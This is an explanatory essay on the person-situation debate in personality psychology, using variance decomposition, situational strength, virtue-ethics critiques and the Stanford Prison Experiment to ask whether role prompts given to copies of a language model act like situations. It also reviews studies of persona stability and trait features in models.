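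Mischel and Shoda explain profiles with a network of thoughts and feelings, which they call a cognitive-affective system. It contains five kinds of elements: ways of interpreting events, expectations, feelings, goals, and skills and plans for acting. A feature of the situation activates some elements, which activate or suppress others and eventually produce behavior. If a girl asks Child 28 to join a game, the child might interpret the invitation as mockery, expect to be laughed at, feel angry and shout at her. Another child might interpret it as a chance to make a friend. The active thoughts change from minute to minute, but the connections between them stay largely the same, so a child keeps responding to invitations in the same way. Mischel reports that computer simulations of such networks produce both stable average levels and stable profiles, so the theory could account for the findings,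 though other theories might as well.

The profiles also changed Mischel's explanation of why people believe in traits. He and Peake had argued in 1982 that people mistake stability over time for consistency across situations. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data on the Carleton students' conscientiousness by calculating if-then profiles. Students who considered themselves consistent had an average profile stability near .5, and those who considered themselves variable had almost none. By 1995, Mischel and Shoda held that the students' sense of their own consistency was accurate and that psychologists had looked for the wrong kind of consistency.

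Later research is more mixed on how common this is. *Idiographic Traits* reports that people have individual personality structures that respond to their situations, but that only some people's structures are consistent over time.

### Dividing behavior into four parts

If-then profiles are one form of person-by-situation interaction, and researchers can compare the size of this interaction with the sizes of the person and situation effects. Lakey (2016) explains the method in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, using invented anxiety scores for three people.

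| | Giving a speech | First date | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Average | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The overall average is 5.9. Person 2 is usually 0.2 points calmer than average, and funerals make people 1.4 points more anxious than average. If nothing else mattered, Person 2's score at a funeral would be 5.9 − 0.2 + 1.4 = 7.1. The actual score is 5, and the difference of −2.1 is the interaction. In general, for a score X, it is

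interaction = X − person's average − situation's average + overall average

When the researcher squares these effects and averages them over the whole table, persons account for 9 percent of the variance, situations for 41 percent, and the interaction between the two for 50 percent.

The 50 percent is too generous, because it includes error. Person 2 may have a particular calm at funerals, or may have slept well the night before this one. A researcher can tell the difference only by measuring the same person in the same kind of situation again. Whatever recurs is interaction and the rest is error, so that

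score = overall average + person effect + situation effect + interaction + error

Lakey collected results from studies of this kind. In the two studies of five-factor traits, students rated how they would behave in a wide range of situations, and one also used peer ratings. In the studies of support, leadership and the video game, and in one of the anxiety studies, the "situations" are other people. For instance, the researchers asked how anxious Richard feels around Stephen rather than at a funeral.

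| Behavior and sample | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-factor traits, Dutch and Italian students | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Five-factor traits, Dutch students and their peers | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Anxiety in imagined situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety around others in therapy groups | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| How supportive someone seems | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| Leadership, as group members rate it | 10% | 40% | 20% |
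| Performance in a two-player video game | 63% | about 0% | 35% |

Where a row adds up to less than 100 percent, the rest (about 64 percent in the first row) is error or comes from sources that the three columns don't cover. Interaction is at least as large as the person effect in every row except the last. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe people by their averages alone. These interactions may not all be stable if-then profiles, since a study that measures everyone once can't separate a lasting pattern from a passing one.

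In the leadership row, the "persons" are the group members who give the ratings, and the "situations" are the leaders they rate. The 40 percent in the situation column therefore reflects the leaders' own qualities, and it means that members largely agree about who leads well. The 10 percent in the person column reflects differences among the raters.

In a video game study, the relative influence of individual skill and particular pairings depended on how performance was measured. Strangers played a war game in pairs, changing partners so that each played with three others. On the objective measure, the players' own skill accounted for 63 percent of the variance in performance and particular pairings for 35 percent. When the players themselves rated performance in the same matches, the figures were 23 and 74 percent.

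### Why the shares depend on who and what is in the sample

Even with a perfect measure, the share of variance due to persons depends on which people are observed, so it isn't a fixed property of human behavior. When an observer rated how talkative Ann and Ben were at a party and a seminar, the variance was 1 between their averages and 4 between the two situations, so persons accounted for 20 percent. If the observer had instead picked a more talkative person and a quieter one, and the variance between situations had stayed the same, persons would have accounted for a larger share.

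| | Party | Seminar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Hugo | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The seminar still makes everyone 4 points quieter, so the variance of the situations is still 4. But Gail's and Hugo's averages also have a variance of 4, so persons now account for 4 / (4 + 4), or 50 percent, of the total variance. The situations' share has dropped from 80 to 50 percent, although the seminar's effect on people hasn't changed.

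The choice of situations matters just as much. If the observer had watched Ann and Ben at two seminars, and both had been one point quieter at one than at the other, the situations would have had a variance of 0.25 and persons would have accounted for 1 / 1.25, or 80 percent. A psychologist could therefore make personality look important by studying very different people in similar situations, or unimportant by studying similar people in very different situations, such as students from one dormitory at a funeral and a football match. An experimenter can likewise change the result for a language model by choosing extreme or mild role prompts.

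Sampling the people and situations that occur in ordinary life would be fairer, and experience sampling comes close. But people partly choose their situations. If Gail goes to four parties a week and Hugo goes to none, some of the difference between their weekly averages comes from the parties, and some of the apparent effect of parties comes from the kind of people who attend them. Laboratory researchers avoid this by putting everyone in the same situations, but then the researchers choose the situations. Neither design gives a single correct figure for how much of behavior comes from the person, though a figure can still be informative if the reader knows which people, situations and measures it describes.

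### Strong and weak situations

Situations also differ in how much room they leave for personality. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, but at a yellow light cautious drivers brake and reckless ones speed up. In 1973, Mischel argued that a situation is powerful when everyone interprets it the same way, expects the same response to be appropriate, has enough reason to give that response, and has the skill to do so. Psychologists later called this situational strength. They expect traits to predict behavior best in weak situations, where people are unsure what to do.

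Many researchers have used this intuitive idea to explain why a trait predicted behavior in one study but not in another. William Cooper and Michael Withey reviewed the evidence in 2009 and found little that tested it directly. Some later evidence supports it. Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio combined many studies of employees and found that conscientiousness predicts job performance better in occupations that give people more discretion. But Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler (2017) found that narcissists' self-promotion didn't depend on how strong the cues in the situation were.

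If a researcher calls a situation strong because everyone behaved alike in it, then the claim that individual differences are small in strong situations is circular, because it is true by definition. The researcher needs a measure of strength that doesn't rely on the behavior, such as outsiders' ratings of how clear the rules are and how serious the consequences of breaking them are.

Differences between people can also shrink without becoming less predictable. Carla and her friends arrived 1 to 4 minutes late for a job interview and 20 to 50 minutes late for a party. The interview was the stronger situation, but the students arrived in the same order both times, so a trait score for punctuality would have predicted lateness equally well at each. Traits lose predictive power when a situation shrinks the differences between people but not the effects of chance. A delayed bus can add three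 minutes to anyone's journey, which would change the order of arrival at the interview but not at the party.

Milgram's experiment was a fairly weak situation in this sense, although it is often used as an example of an overpowering one. About 65 percent of participants obeyed to the end and 35 percent did not. The variance of a yes-or-no behavior is the proportion of people who do it multiplied by the proportion who don't, which here is .65 × .35 = .23. The highest possible value is .25, when people split evenly. The experiment made many people do something terrible, but it left nearly as much room for individual differences as a situation can.

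### The philosophers' stronger claim

Some philosophers drew a more radical conclusion from the same experiments. They used them to criticize virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy centered on developing good character traits such as honesty and courage. In 1999, Gilbert Harman argued that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in. Observers call a man callous when he walks past someone slumped in a doorway, but Darley and Batson's seminary students mostly walked past because they were late. Harman thought that people routinely make this mistake of overlooking the situation. If they do, their confidence that others have character traits is poor evidence that such traits exist.

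John Doris made a more limited argument in *Lack of Character* (2002). A "global" trait, in his terms, appears in many different situations, so that an honest person is honest about money, exams and marriage. He reasoned that if people's behavior came from global traits, researchers would see a high degree of consistency across situations, and they don't. One of his main examples was a 1972 experiment in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. Just after each caller left the booth, a woman dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. A tendency to help that depends on finding a dime would hardly count as a virtue. Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, but Doris's argument doesn't depend on it, since he could also rely on the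 low correlations in Hartshorne and May's data.

Doris accepted that people behave consistently when the same situation recurs, and he proposed replacing global traits with narrow "local" ones. For example, a sailor may be reliably brave in rough weather with friends aboard but timid in an argument. Similarly, a child might never copy from an answer key but always pocket loose coins.

The experiments with one observation per person are weak evidence for either Harman or Doris. Darley and Batson saw each student pass the doorway once, so they could show that hurry reduces helping, but not whether the students who helped would also have been the most helpful somewhere else. Hartshorne and May observed the same children repeatedly, and their correlations of about .20 are much better evidence for Doris's view that broad traits are too weak to support the claims moral philosophers base on them.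 Because these correlations are above zero, they are harder to reconcile with Harman's suggestion that there are no traits.

In a leading reply in 2004, Rachana Kamtekar argued that the experimenters treated a trait as a habit of producing one kind of act, such as stopping to help, whatever the situation. In the older philosophical tradition, a virtue is a way of reasoning about everything that matters in a situation, so a good person may sensibly act differently when different things are at stake. A hurried student, for example, may have been thinking of the people waiting for his talk. In a similar experiment in 1978, Batson and colleagues found that hurried students were more likely to stop if they believed the experimenter didn't much need them, which gives this explanation some support.

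If a defender of virtue can always reply that someone had a good reason, no behavior could ever count against the person's having the virtue. To avoid this, the defender has to find out how people see their situations and then predict what they will do. The camp researchers did roughly this when they built their categories from the children's own descriptions.

An if-then profile looks a lot like a list of local traits, and Doris and Mischel could describe the same person with the same list. They differ over what to expect in a new situation. Suppose Carla is late for parties and restaurant dinners but always on time for work. If these are separate local traits, we can't use them to predict how she will behave when a friend offers to drive her to a concert. If she is late because she hates arriving first and sitting alone, she should be ready when the friend arrives, since she will have company.

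## What a role prompt corresponds to in human life

The case for treating a role prompt as a situation comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. People remain the same individuals while changes of situation change their behavior.
2. A role prompt changes a model's input and leaves its weights alone.
3. So a role prompt stands to a model as a situation stands to a person.
4. So copies in different roles are one individual in different circumstances.

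If the argument works, the company with fifty copies has one employee in fifty settings, and its manager should hesitate to count thirty approvals of a plan as thirty separate opinions. Both sides of the psychologists' dispute could accept step 1, and step 2 describes how models run. Step 3 is much less secure, because step 2 covers only where a role prompt enters the model, which is the same whatever the prompt contains.

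Suppose the employer of an accountant named Nora writes to tell her that the tax office is auditing the firm, that she is now the firm's internal auditor, or that she should play a very outgoing colleague at Friday's training exercise. Each letter comes from outside her and leaves her the same person, but someone who watched her afterward would learn different things depending on the letter. Her behavior during the tax audit would show how she copes with scrutiny, while her performance on Friday would mostly show what she thinks outgoing people are like and how well she can act.

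If "situation" means anything that reaches an individual from outside, step 3 is true but uninformative, because even a request to act a part counts as a situation. Step 3 helps the manager only if it means that a model's behavior under a role prompt shows how that model responds to circumstances, as Nora's behavior during the audit shows how she responds to them. Whether this is true may depend on the prompt. "Your firm is being audited" describes a circumstance, "You are the auditor" assigns a social role, and "You are highly extraverted" describes a person for the model to portray.

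### "Your firm is being audited"

This prompt doesn't specify what the person receiving the news is like. Because both models receive the same prompt, it can't explain why one might list the receipts to collect while another suggests calling a lawyer. The prompt is much like the hurry in Darley and Batson's study, in which seminary students were told that they were late but not what kind of people they were.

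The match isn't perfect even here. The students believed they were late for a real appointment, while the model has only a sentence, which it may treat as fact, fiction or a test. A closer comparison is with the studies in Lakey's collection that asked people how anxious they would be in imagined situations. Their answers are informative, though people may feel differently at a funeral than they expected to. The prompt becomes more like a real audit if the model also has ledgers to search and an inspector's emails to answer.

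### "You are the auditor"

Most people occupy several social roles at once, and psychologists have asked them to describe their personalities in each. Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, gave 193 students at the University of Rochester a list of 40 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "careless". The students rated how well each adjective described them on a scale from 1 to 8, first in general and then as a student, an employee, a son or daughter, a friend and a romantic partner. The researchers added up the ratings that belonged to each of the Big Five traits. The average scores were:

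| Trait | Student | Employee | Son or daughter | Friend | Romantic partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 54 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 63 |
| Neuroticism | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Agreeableness | 61 | 64 | 59 | 63 | 63 |
| Conscientiousness | 72 | 77 | 71 | 67 | 70 |
| Openness | 27 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 30 |

The traits have different numbers of adjectives, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Extraversion has ten adjectives, so the average rating per adjective rose by about one point on the eight-point scale from the student role to the friend role. The students also described themselves as most conscientious at work and least conscientious with friends.

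These differences say nothing about rank order. For that, Sheldon and colleagues calculated a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) for each trait, which is high when the same people score high in every role. It ranged from .83 to .92. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backward for five roles gives the average correlation between any two of them:

r = α / (5 − 4α)

The lowest coefficient, .83, corresponds to a correlation of .83 / (5 − 3.32) = .49, and the highest corresponds to .70. A second study, with 116 students, gave coefficients of .82 to .90, which correspond to correlations of .48 to .64. So although the students described themselves as more outgoing with friends than in class, those who were more outgoing than other students in one role tended to be so in the others.

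Correlations of .5 to .7 are far higher than Hartshorne and May's .20 or Mischel and Peake's .13. One likely reason is that Sheldon and colleagues had only self-ratings, all collected in one session, which can exaggerate consistency. The differences between roles could be exaggerated too, since students who rate each role on a separate page can get the impression that they ought to differ from role to role.

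Other researchers also found both change and consistency. In *One Personality, Multiple Selves*, middle-aged women described themselves differently as workers, friends and parents, yet their descriptions correlated highly across those roles. Diehl, Jacobs and Hastings found that 188 adults' descriptions of themselves in particular roles also showed considerable stability over time.

People differ in how much their personalities seem to change from role to role, and psychologists have disagreed about whether a large change is a useful skill or a sign of trouble. *The Divided Self* (Donahue, Robins and colleagues, 1993) studied this in college students and middle-aged women, using a measure called self-concept differentiation. Sheldon and colleagues calculate a version of it by correlating a person's adjective self-ratings for every pair of roles and subtracting the average correlation from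 1, so an average correlation of .70 gives a score of .30.

In both of Donahue and colleagues' samples, people with high differentiation scores tended to be less well adjusted and, for example, more depressed. The researchers concluded that high differentiation shows a fragmented self rather than a talent for fitting into roles. In Sheldon and colleagues' first study, differentiation correlated .34 with anxiety and .37 with depression. *The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment* (2013), which combined the research on this question, supports the link overall but finds it stronger in more individualistic cultures. An American who acts differently with parents and friends may feel false in a way that someone from a less individualistic culture doesn't.

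None of these researchers treated a woman who is orderly at work and careless at home as two people, even when they called her self divided. She has one body and one continuous life, so they never had to work out how many individuals they were studying. Their studies therefore don't test step 4 of the argument, though they do support step 1.

Donahue and colleagues also found that the middle-aged women who often changed jobs and relationships, or were dissatisfied with how they performed in their roles, had more differentiated selves nine years later. Human roles may therefore change the people who occupy them. A model prompted to act as an auditor for a week has the same weights afterward, and no trace of the role remains unless someone saves the conversation.

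A human auditor has training, a manager, legal duties, access to the books and colleagues who are nervous around her. These are parts of her situation, and they would affect her even if she forgot her job title. The prompt "You are the auditor" provides none of them. But the model's training included a great deal of text about auditors and their reputation for being careful, so the prompt partly describes a person. A company can supply much of the missing situation by giving the auditor copy of the model real receipts, the authority to block payments and other copies that have to answer its questions. Whether the prompt is more like a job or a part in a play therefore depends on the system it is used in.

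People don't always draw a clear line between doing a job and playing a part. A waiter who smiles at a rude customer, for example, is doing his job and also putting on an act. Sheldon and colleagues asked students how far they agreed, for each of their roles, with statements such as "I have freely chosen this way of being" and "I am only this way because I have to be." The students felt most genuine as friends and less so as students and employees. The more genuine they felt in a role, relative to their average across roles, the more extraverted and less neurotic they said they were in it.

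### "You are highly extraverted"

This prompt describes what someone is like and leaves the model to produce what such a person would write. It doesn't mention any situation the model faces. The closest well-studied human case comes from research on faking in personality tests. In a typical experiment, people answer a questionnaire honestly and then answer it again as if trying to make the best possible impression on an employer.

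Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones combined the results of such experiments in 1999. When the same people answered both ways, the instruction raised their scores by about half a standard deviation on agreeableness and about nine-tenths on emotional stability. The first increase would move an average person past 69 percent of honest respondents, and the second past 82 percent. Psychologists have been less sure that real job applicants distort their answers this much.

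Trying to look good and trying to answer as a particular kind of person are slightly different tasks, but both require people to work out which answers fit a target and choose those. Some studies have found that applicants' scores rise most on the characteristics that matter for the job, as one would expect if they picture the ideal employee and answer as that person. These higher scores don't show that applicants became more conscientious between the two questionnaires.

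Portraying an extravert and going to a party can both raise someone's extraversion score, so the average doesn't show which happened. The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are for the four students from the lateness example.

| | Usual behavior | At a party | Answering as a highly extraverted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Elsa | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Finn | 5 | 7 | 6 |
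| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The party makes everyone two points more extraverted, so party scores correlate +1 with usual behavior. The instruction raises the average even more, but scores under it have zero correlation with usual behavior. The remaining differences in the last column come from how each student imagines an extravert, or from how willing they are to use the top of the scale. A researcher who has only the averages could easily mistake a performance for a reaction to a situation. In real life the contrast is less sharp, because parties change people's order somewhat and performers usually show some of their own personality.

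To make this comparison for language models, a researcher needs to test several different models, each with and without the prompt. Fifty copies of one model would not work, because without a role they differ only by chance and have no stable ranking that the prompt could preserve or change.

Treating an instruction to portray an extravert as a very strong situation, like a red light, doesn't save step 3. A reckless driver who stops at a red light does so because she herself wants to avoid a fine or a crash. But when Carla ticks "I love large parties" as part of an exercise, she isn't describing herself, and she could stop the exercise and give her own answer.

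It's less clear what would count as a model's own answer. The obvious candidate is the answer it gives in its default character, but a skeptic could say that character is just another role the model has learned, though more thoroughly than the others.

### The Stanford Prison Experiment

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly divided male college students into guards and prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners became very distressed, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. The study became the most famous evidence that a social role can override a person's character. If that is what happened, a role prompt that turns a polite model harsh would have a close human parallel.

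Random assignment makes it unlikely that the guards were crueler than the prisoners to begin with, but it doesn't show which part of being a guard changed them. They had a circumstance (a prison, with uniforms and shifts), a role, and instructions on how to play it. Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants. In 2019, he reported that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners, that nobody had told them they were subjects of the study too, and that the participants were almost never completely absorbed in the situation. Much of the prison's routine came from a smaller mock prison that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had run three months earlier.

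In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, a group of psychologists use archival recordings to argue that being assigned the role of guard didn't by itself make anyone cruel. Critics disagree about what the guards were doing. A guest post in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* describes the study as "a drama enacted by subjects pretending to be guards and inmates." Dave Eshelman, one of the harshest guards, later gave this view some support when he said he had invented a character, partly from a prison film. A post on Macmillan Learning's site for psychology teachers argues that the guards did have a powerful role, that of experimenter's assistant. On that reading, they were harsh because they thought the research needed it.

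The guards' acts could have been a reaction to the prison, a job done for a professor, or a performance. Zimbardo's design can't separate these explanations because every guard worked in the prison, held the role and received the coaching. To separate them, a researcher would have needed some guards without coaching and some coached students in an ordinary room.

Reicher and Haslam came closer to the first of these in a study with the BBC, reported in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). They too randomly divided men into guards and prisoners in a purpose-built institution, this time for eight days, but they didn't direct how the guards treated the prisoners. The guards failed to identify with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people act on a role when they identify with the group it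 belongs to. They also argued that people come to accept tyranny when groups fail and leave them powerless.

In *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Zimbardo (2006) questioned whether research made for television was legitimate science. He had a reason to defend his own experiment, but cameras are a fair concern. A guard who knows that his family will watch him on the BBC may be gentle for that reason alone. The two studies also took place thirty years apart and in different countries, so the absence of coaching is only one of several possible explanations for the different result. The BBC study shows that a uniform and the title of guard are not always enough to make people treat prisoners harshly.

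Demand characteristics are cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter hopes to find. Martin Orne, who used the term in 1962, argued that participants usually want to be good subjects and help the study succeed. He had looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. In one attempt, he gave each participant some 2,000 sheets of additions and told them to keep working until he came back. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. Other participants tore up each sheet after completing it and went on to the next. When Orne asked them why, they usually explained that they had decided it was some kind of endurance test.

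In 1975, Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi tested whether the Stanford guards could have guessed what Zimbardo expected. They described the setup to other college students. About four in five identified the hypothesis, and about nine in ten predicted that the guards would be hostile. This shows that ordinary students already knew how guards were expected to behave. It doesn't prove that the real guards were only obliging the experimenters, since people can also correctly predict a genuine reaction, such as someone pulling their hand away from a hot stove.

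A language model was probably trained on the script too, along with decades of commentary on it. Role prompts are also often much more explicit than any cue Orne had in mind. A participant has to infer from the setting what the experimenter wants, whereas a model can be told directly, "You are a ruthless prison guard." If the model then writes cruel orders, this shows that it can follow an instruction and has learned how ruthless guards behave. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence that power corrupts language models.

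Ordinary system prompts mix these ingredients as thoroughly as Zimbardo did. A company might write, "You are our auditor. Fraud has cost us millions this year. Be suspicious of every claim." If the auditor copy rejects an honest receipt, the role, the circumstance or the coaching could be responsible. With models, though, a researcher can easily run the experiment that Zimbardo didn't. The researcher can include or leave out each of the three sentences and test all eight resulting prompts on the same receipts. If the copy rejects honest receipts only in the versions that tell it to be suspicious, the job title wasn't the cause.

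### Where researchers place the person

Even with a perfectly designed prompt, step 3 compares the model with a person, and researchers disagree about what counts as the person. Harry and Feng say it is the stored description, so a new description means a new person. Step 4 holds only if the person is the underlying model, as researchers assume when they compare several models on the same tasks.

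*From Representations to Behaviors*, by Ruikang Zhang, Shuo Wang and Qi Su, looks for personality traits in the model's internal activity instead. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they prepared 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one high on the trait and one low. Then they looked for features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness, for instance, was active in 347 of the high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low ones.

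The researchers then strengthened or weakened the chosen feature while the model gave advice about realistic situations, and counted how often it picked the option typical of someone high on the trait. They compared the results with those from a persona prompt that told the model to be high or low on the trait.

| Trait | No change | Feature strengthened | Feature weakened | High-trait prompt | Low-trait prompt |
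|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% | 40% | 57% | 21% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 40% |

Changing one feature shifted neuroticism a lot but barely affected openness, for which the prompt was more effective. At least 94 percent of the model's answers remained coherent and usable after the researchers changed a feature, so the shifts weren't a side effect of breaking the model. The study covers only one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that is small by current standards, with 8 billion weights.

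These results show that a model can contain something that affects its choices in many situations, as a trait is supposed to, but they don't yet show that it's the model's own trait. The agreeableness feature, for example, is active when the text expresses empathy or compassion, so its level changes with whatever the model is reading or writing. In a person, we would call that a state. For the model to have a trait in the sense used here, the feature would need a typical level that recurs across roles and differs from the level in other models. Zhang and colleagues set the level themselves, which tests what the feature does but doesn't measure its usual level.

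If the features do change with the prompt, "You are highly extraverted" might work by activating the same feature that the researchers strengthened by hand. The prompt would then change the "person" in their sense without changing any weights. Someone who identifies the person with an internal feature can therefore accept step 2 and still reject step 3.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) go further in *Role play with large language models*, suggesting that we think of a chatbot's output as role play, where the model produces what its character would plausibly say. On their view, the polite assistant is also a character, and there is no truer voice behind it. This is partly meant to let people talk about a chatbot's "beliefs" in everyday language without assuming that it has any. For example, a chatbot playing a liar can produce lies without the model intending to deceive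 anyone.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a model differs from a human actor. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may say it has picked one, but if the user asks for the final answer again from the same point in the conversation, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. The researchers therefore describe the model as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation continues.

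The example is good evidence against a hidden object, but weaker evidence against lasting tendencies. Someone who can't decide what to have for dinner can still be a cautious person. A model that names a pencil in one run and a teapot in the next might be wordy and eager to please in both. If tendencies like these set a model apart from others in every part it played, that would be a problem for the role-play view, because the tendencies would belong to the player.

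The choice of where to place the person changes how many individuals the company has, even though nothing about its fifty copies changes:

| Where the person is | What a new role prompt does | Individuals among the fifty copies |
|---|---|---|
| The role description | Creates another person | 50 |
| The underlying model | Gives the same person new circumstances | 1 |
| An internal feature | Changes the person if it changes the feature's level | Between 1 and 50 |
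| Nowhere (the role-play view) | Starts another character | None, only 50 characters |

Step 4 could also be right about the number even if step 3 is wrong about the reason. An actor who plays an auditor on Monday and a critic on Tuesday is one individual, though neither part is a circumstance of the actor's own life. An actor who has never understood depreciation won't understand it in either role, so agreement between the auditor and the critic about the accounts shouldn't reassure anyone.

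## How much assigned roles and situations change what a model does

In *Stable Personas* (January 2026), Jana Gonnermann-Müller and her colleagues gave seven language models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms, then had the models fill in an ADHD questionnaire. The persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in scores, and the choice of model for 0.3 percent. If those shares held generally, a company could mostly ignore which model it buys and focus on the prompt.

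Three of the four conditions gave the models a persona, and the fourth gave them none. The strong persona often lost focus, misplaced things and interrupted people, the moderate one sometimes did, and the low one rarely did. The researchers wrote each persona in three ways: a description, a paraphrase in a different order, and a set of ratings such as "Inattention (6/7)". They ran each combination about 50 times, for 3,473 conversations in total.

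In each conversation, the model described a typical workday in the first person and completed a 12-item scale scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven models also rated the descriptions on the observer version of the scale, without seeing the persona. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models' (ICC = .95).

| Persona | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
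|---|---|---|
| Strong | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the models had no persona. They claimed a fair number of symptoms on the questionnaire but wrote about days that showed almost none. GPT OSS, for example, averaged 17.5 on the questionnaire and 0.3 in the observers' ratings. So a model's answers about itself can be a poor guide to what it does, and much of the research on role prompts relies on such answers.

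### Where the 92 percent comes from

The published averages roughly reproduce the 92 percent. The averages of the four conditions have a variance of about 118, and scores within a condition have a variance of about 9, so the persona accounts for 118 / 127, or 93 percent, of the total variance. The variance between conditions is so large mainly because the low and strong personas are 28 points apart on a 36-point scale, a distance the researchers chose when they wrote the prompts.

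A variance share always depends on which individuals and situations are sampled, and here that choice makes a large difference. The table below gives the persona's share of the variance for pairs of conditions, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Conditions compared | Persona's share of self-reports | Persona's share of observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low and strong | 98% | 95% |
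| Low and none | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate and strong | 71% | 31% |
| Moderate and none | 17% | 84% |

These figures all come from the same conversations. Comparing only the moderate persona with no persona would have given 17 percent, which could be used to argue that personas hardly matter. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues use the 92 percent figure mainly to confirm that their prompts worked. They base their claim that personas are stable on the 6.8 percent of variance not explained by persona, model or wording.

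The prompts and the questionnaire also cover the same symptoms. If a prompt says "you frequently struggle to maintain attention" and the next question is about attention, a high score mostly reflects what the prompt said. The observer ratings are better evidence, since the model had to turn the persona into a story. But the request for that story invited the model to include moments of "distraction" and "frustration", which made the persona's symptoms easy to work in.

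Every model described a workday, so differences between situations could not account for any of the variance. If half the models had planned a budget instead, the symptoms might have been much less visible, and that difference would have increased the total variance and reduced the persona's share. The 92 percent is a share of the variation among workday descriptions by models that were mostly instructed to have more or fewer symptoms.

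The model's tiny share of the variance needs the same caution, because the 28-point gap between personas in the full analysis is much larger than the differences between models. Without a persona, average self-reports ranged from 7.9 for DeepSeek to 17.9 for Claude, and the choice of model accounted for roughly 53 percent of the variance in self-reports and 63 percent in observer ratings. With the strong persona, the model still accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in observer ratings.

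The statistical analysis also had no term for differences between models in how they respond to the same persona, so it counted those differences as unexplained variation. For example, when the prompt assigned moderate symptoms, Claude's average self-report fell from 17.9 to 15.7, while GPT OSS's rose from 17.5 to 22.1.

### How a persona fades

In a second experiment, the models talked about their workday for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple, neutral questions. The researchers collected ratings after turns 6, 12 and 18 in 1,370 conversations. Models with the strong persona described themselves consistently, with an average self-report of 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. But observers' average rating of how much the persona showed fell from 17.5 to 15.3 and then to 14.0. For the moderate persona, the observers' rating fell by 2.4 points.

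The company's manager could easily miss a change like this, because by the end of a long meeting, a copy told to be suspicious might be accepting claims with little scrutiny while still describing itself as suspicious. With the strong persona, the drop was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini.

The fall of 3.5 points is a fifth of the rating at turn 6, but the turn accounts for only 1.3 percent of the variance in observer ratings. The persona accounts for 80.3 percent, again because the personas differ so much. A manager who saw only the 1.3 percent would probably conclude that little changes over a conversation.

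The ratings may have fallen for reasons other than the models drifting out of character. The conversation may have moved on to topics where ADHD symptoms have less reason to appear, and the bland partner gave the models little to react to. The observers also rated everything said so far, so the longer text may have changed how they judged it. If they simply averaged over all the turns, a rating of 17.5 for the first six and 14.0 for all eighteen would put the last twelve at about 12.3, which is a larger drop than the ratings show. The observers also agreed with each other less as the conversations went on, which makes the later ratings less reliable.

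### The same personality in four conversations

To find out what situations do, researchers have to vary them. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a model prompts that were high or low on one Big Five trait, such as "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". The model then took part in four kinds of conversation with a partner that had no assigned personality:

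- In ice-breaking, it answered casual questions about itself.
- In negotiation, it played a buyer who wants a refund from a seller, while the seller wants the buyer to remove a bad review.
- In the survival task, the two agents had to agree on which of five artworks to save first from a museum fire, starting from opposite rankings.
- In the empathy task, it replied to someone in distress, such as a person who had failed an exam again.

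Another language model rated the personality shown in each conversation. The ratings differed most clearly between high and low prompts in ice-breaking and the survival task, and less clearly in negotiation and empathy.

Situational strength is a natural explanation, but it doesn't fit the negotiation results. When someone has just failed an exam, nearly everybody knows to comfort them, so even a cold character has little room to be cold. A casual question about hobbies leaves much more freedom. If this explanation is correct, the situation should also have made the agents act more alike in the negotiation. Instead, agreeable buyers gave up more than 40 percent of the refund by the end, while disagreeable buyers gave up less than 10 percent for most of the conversation.

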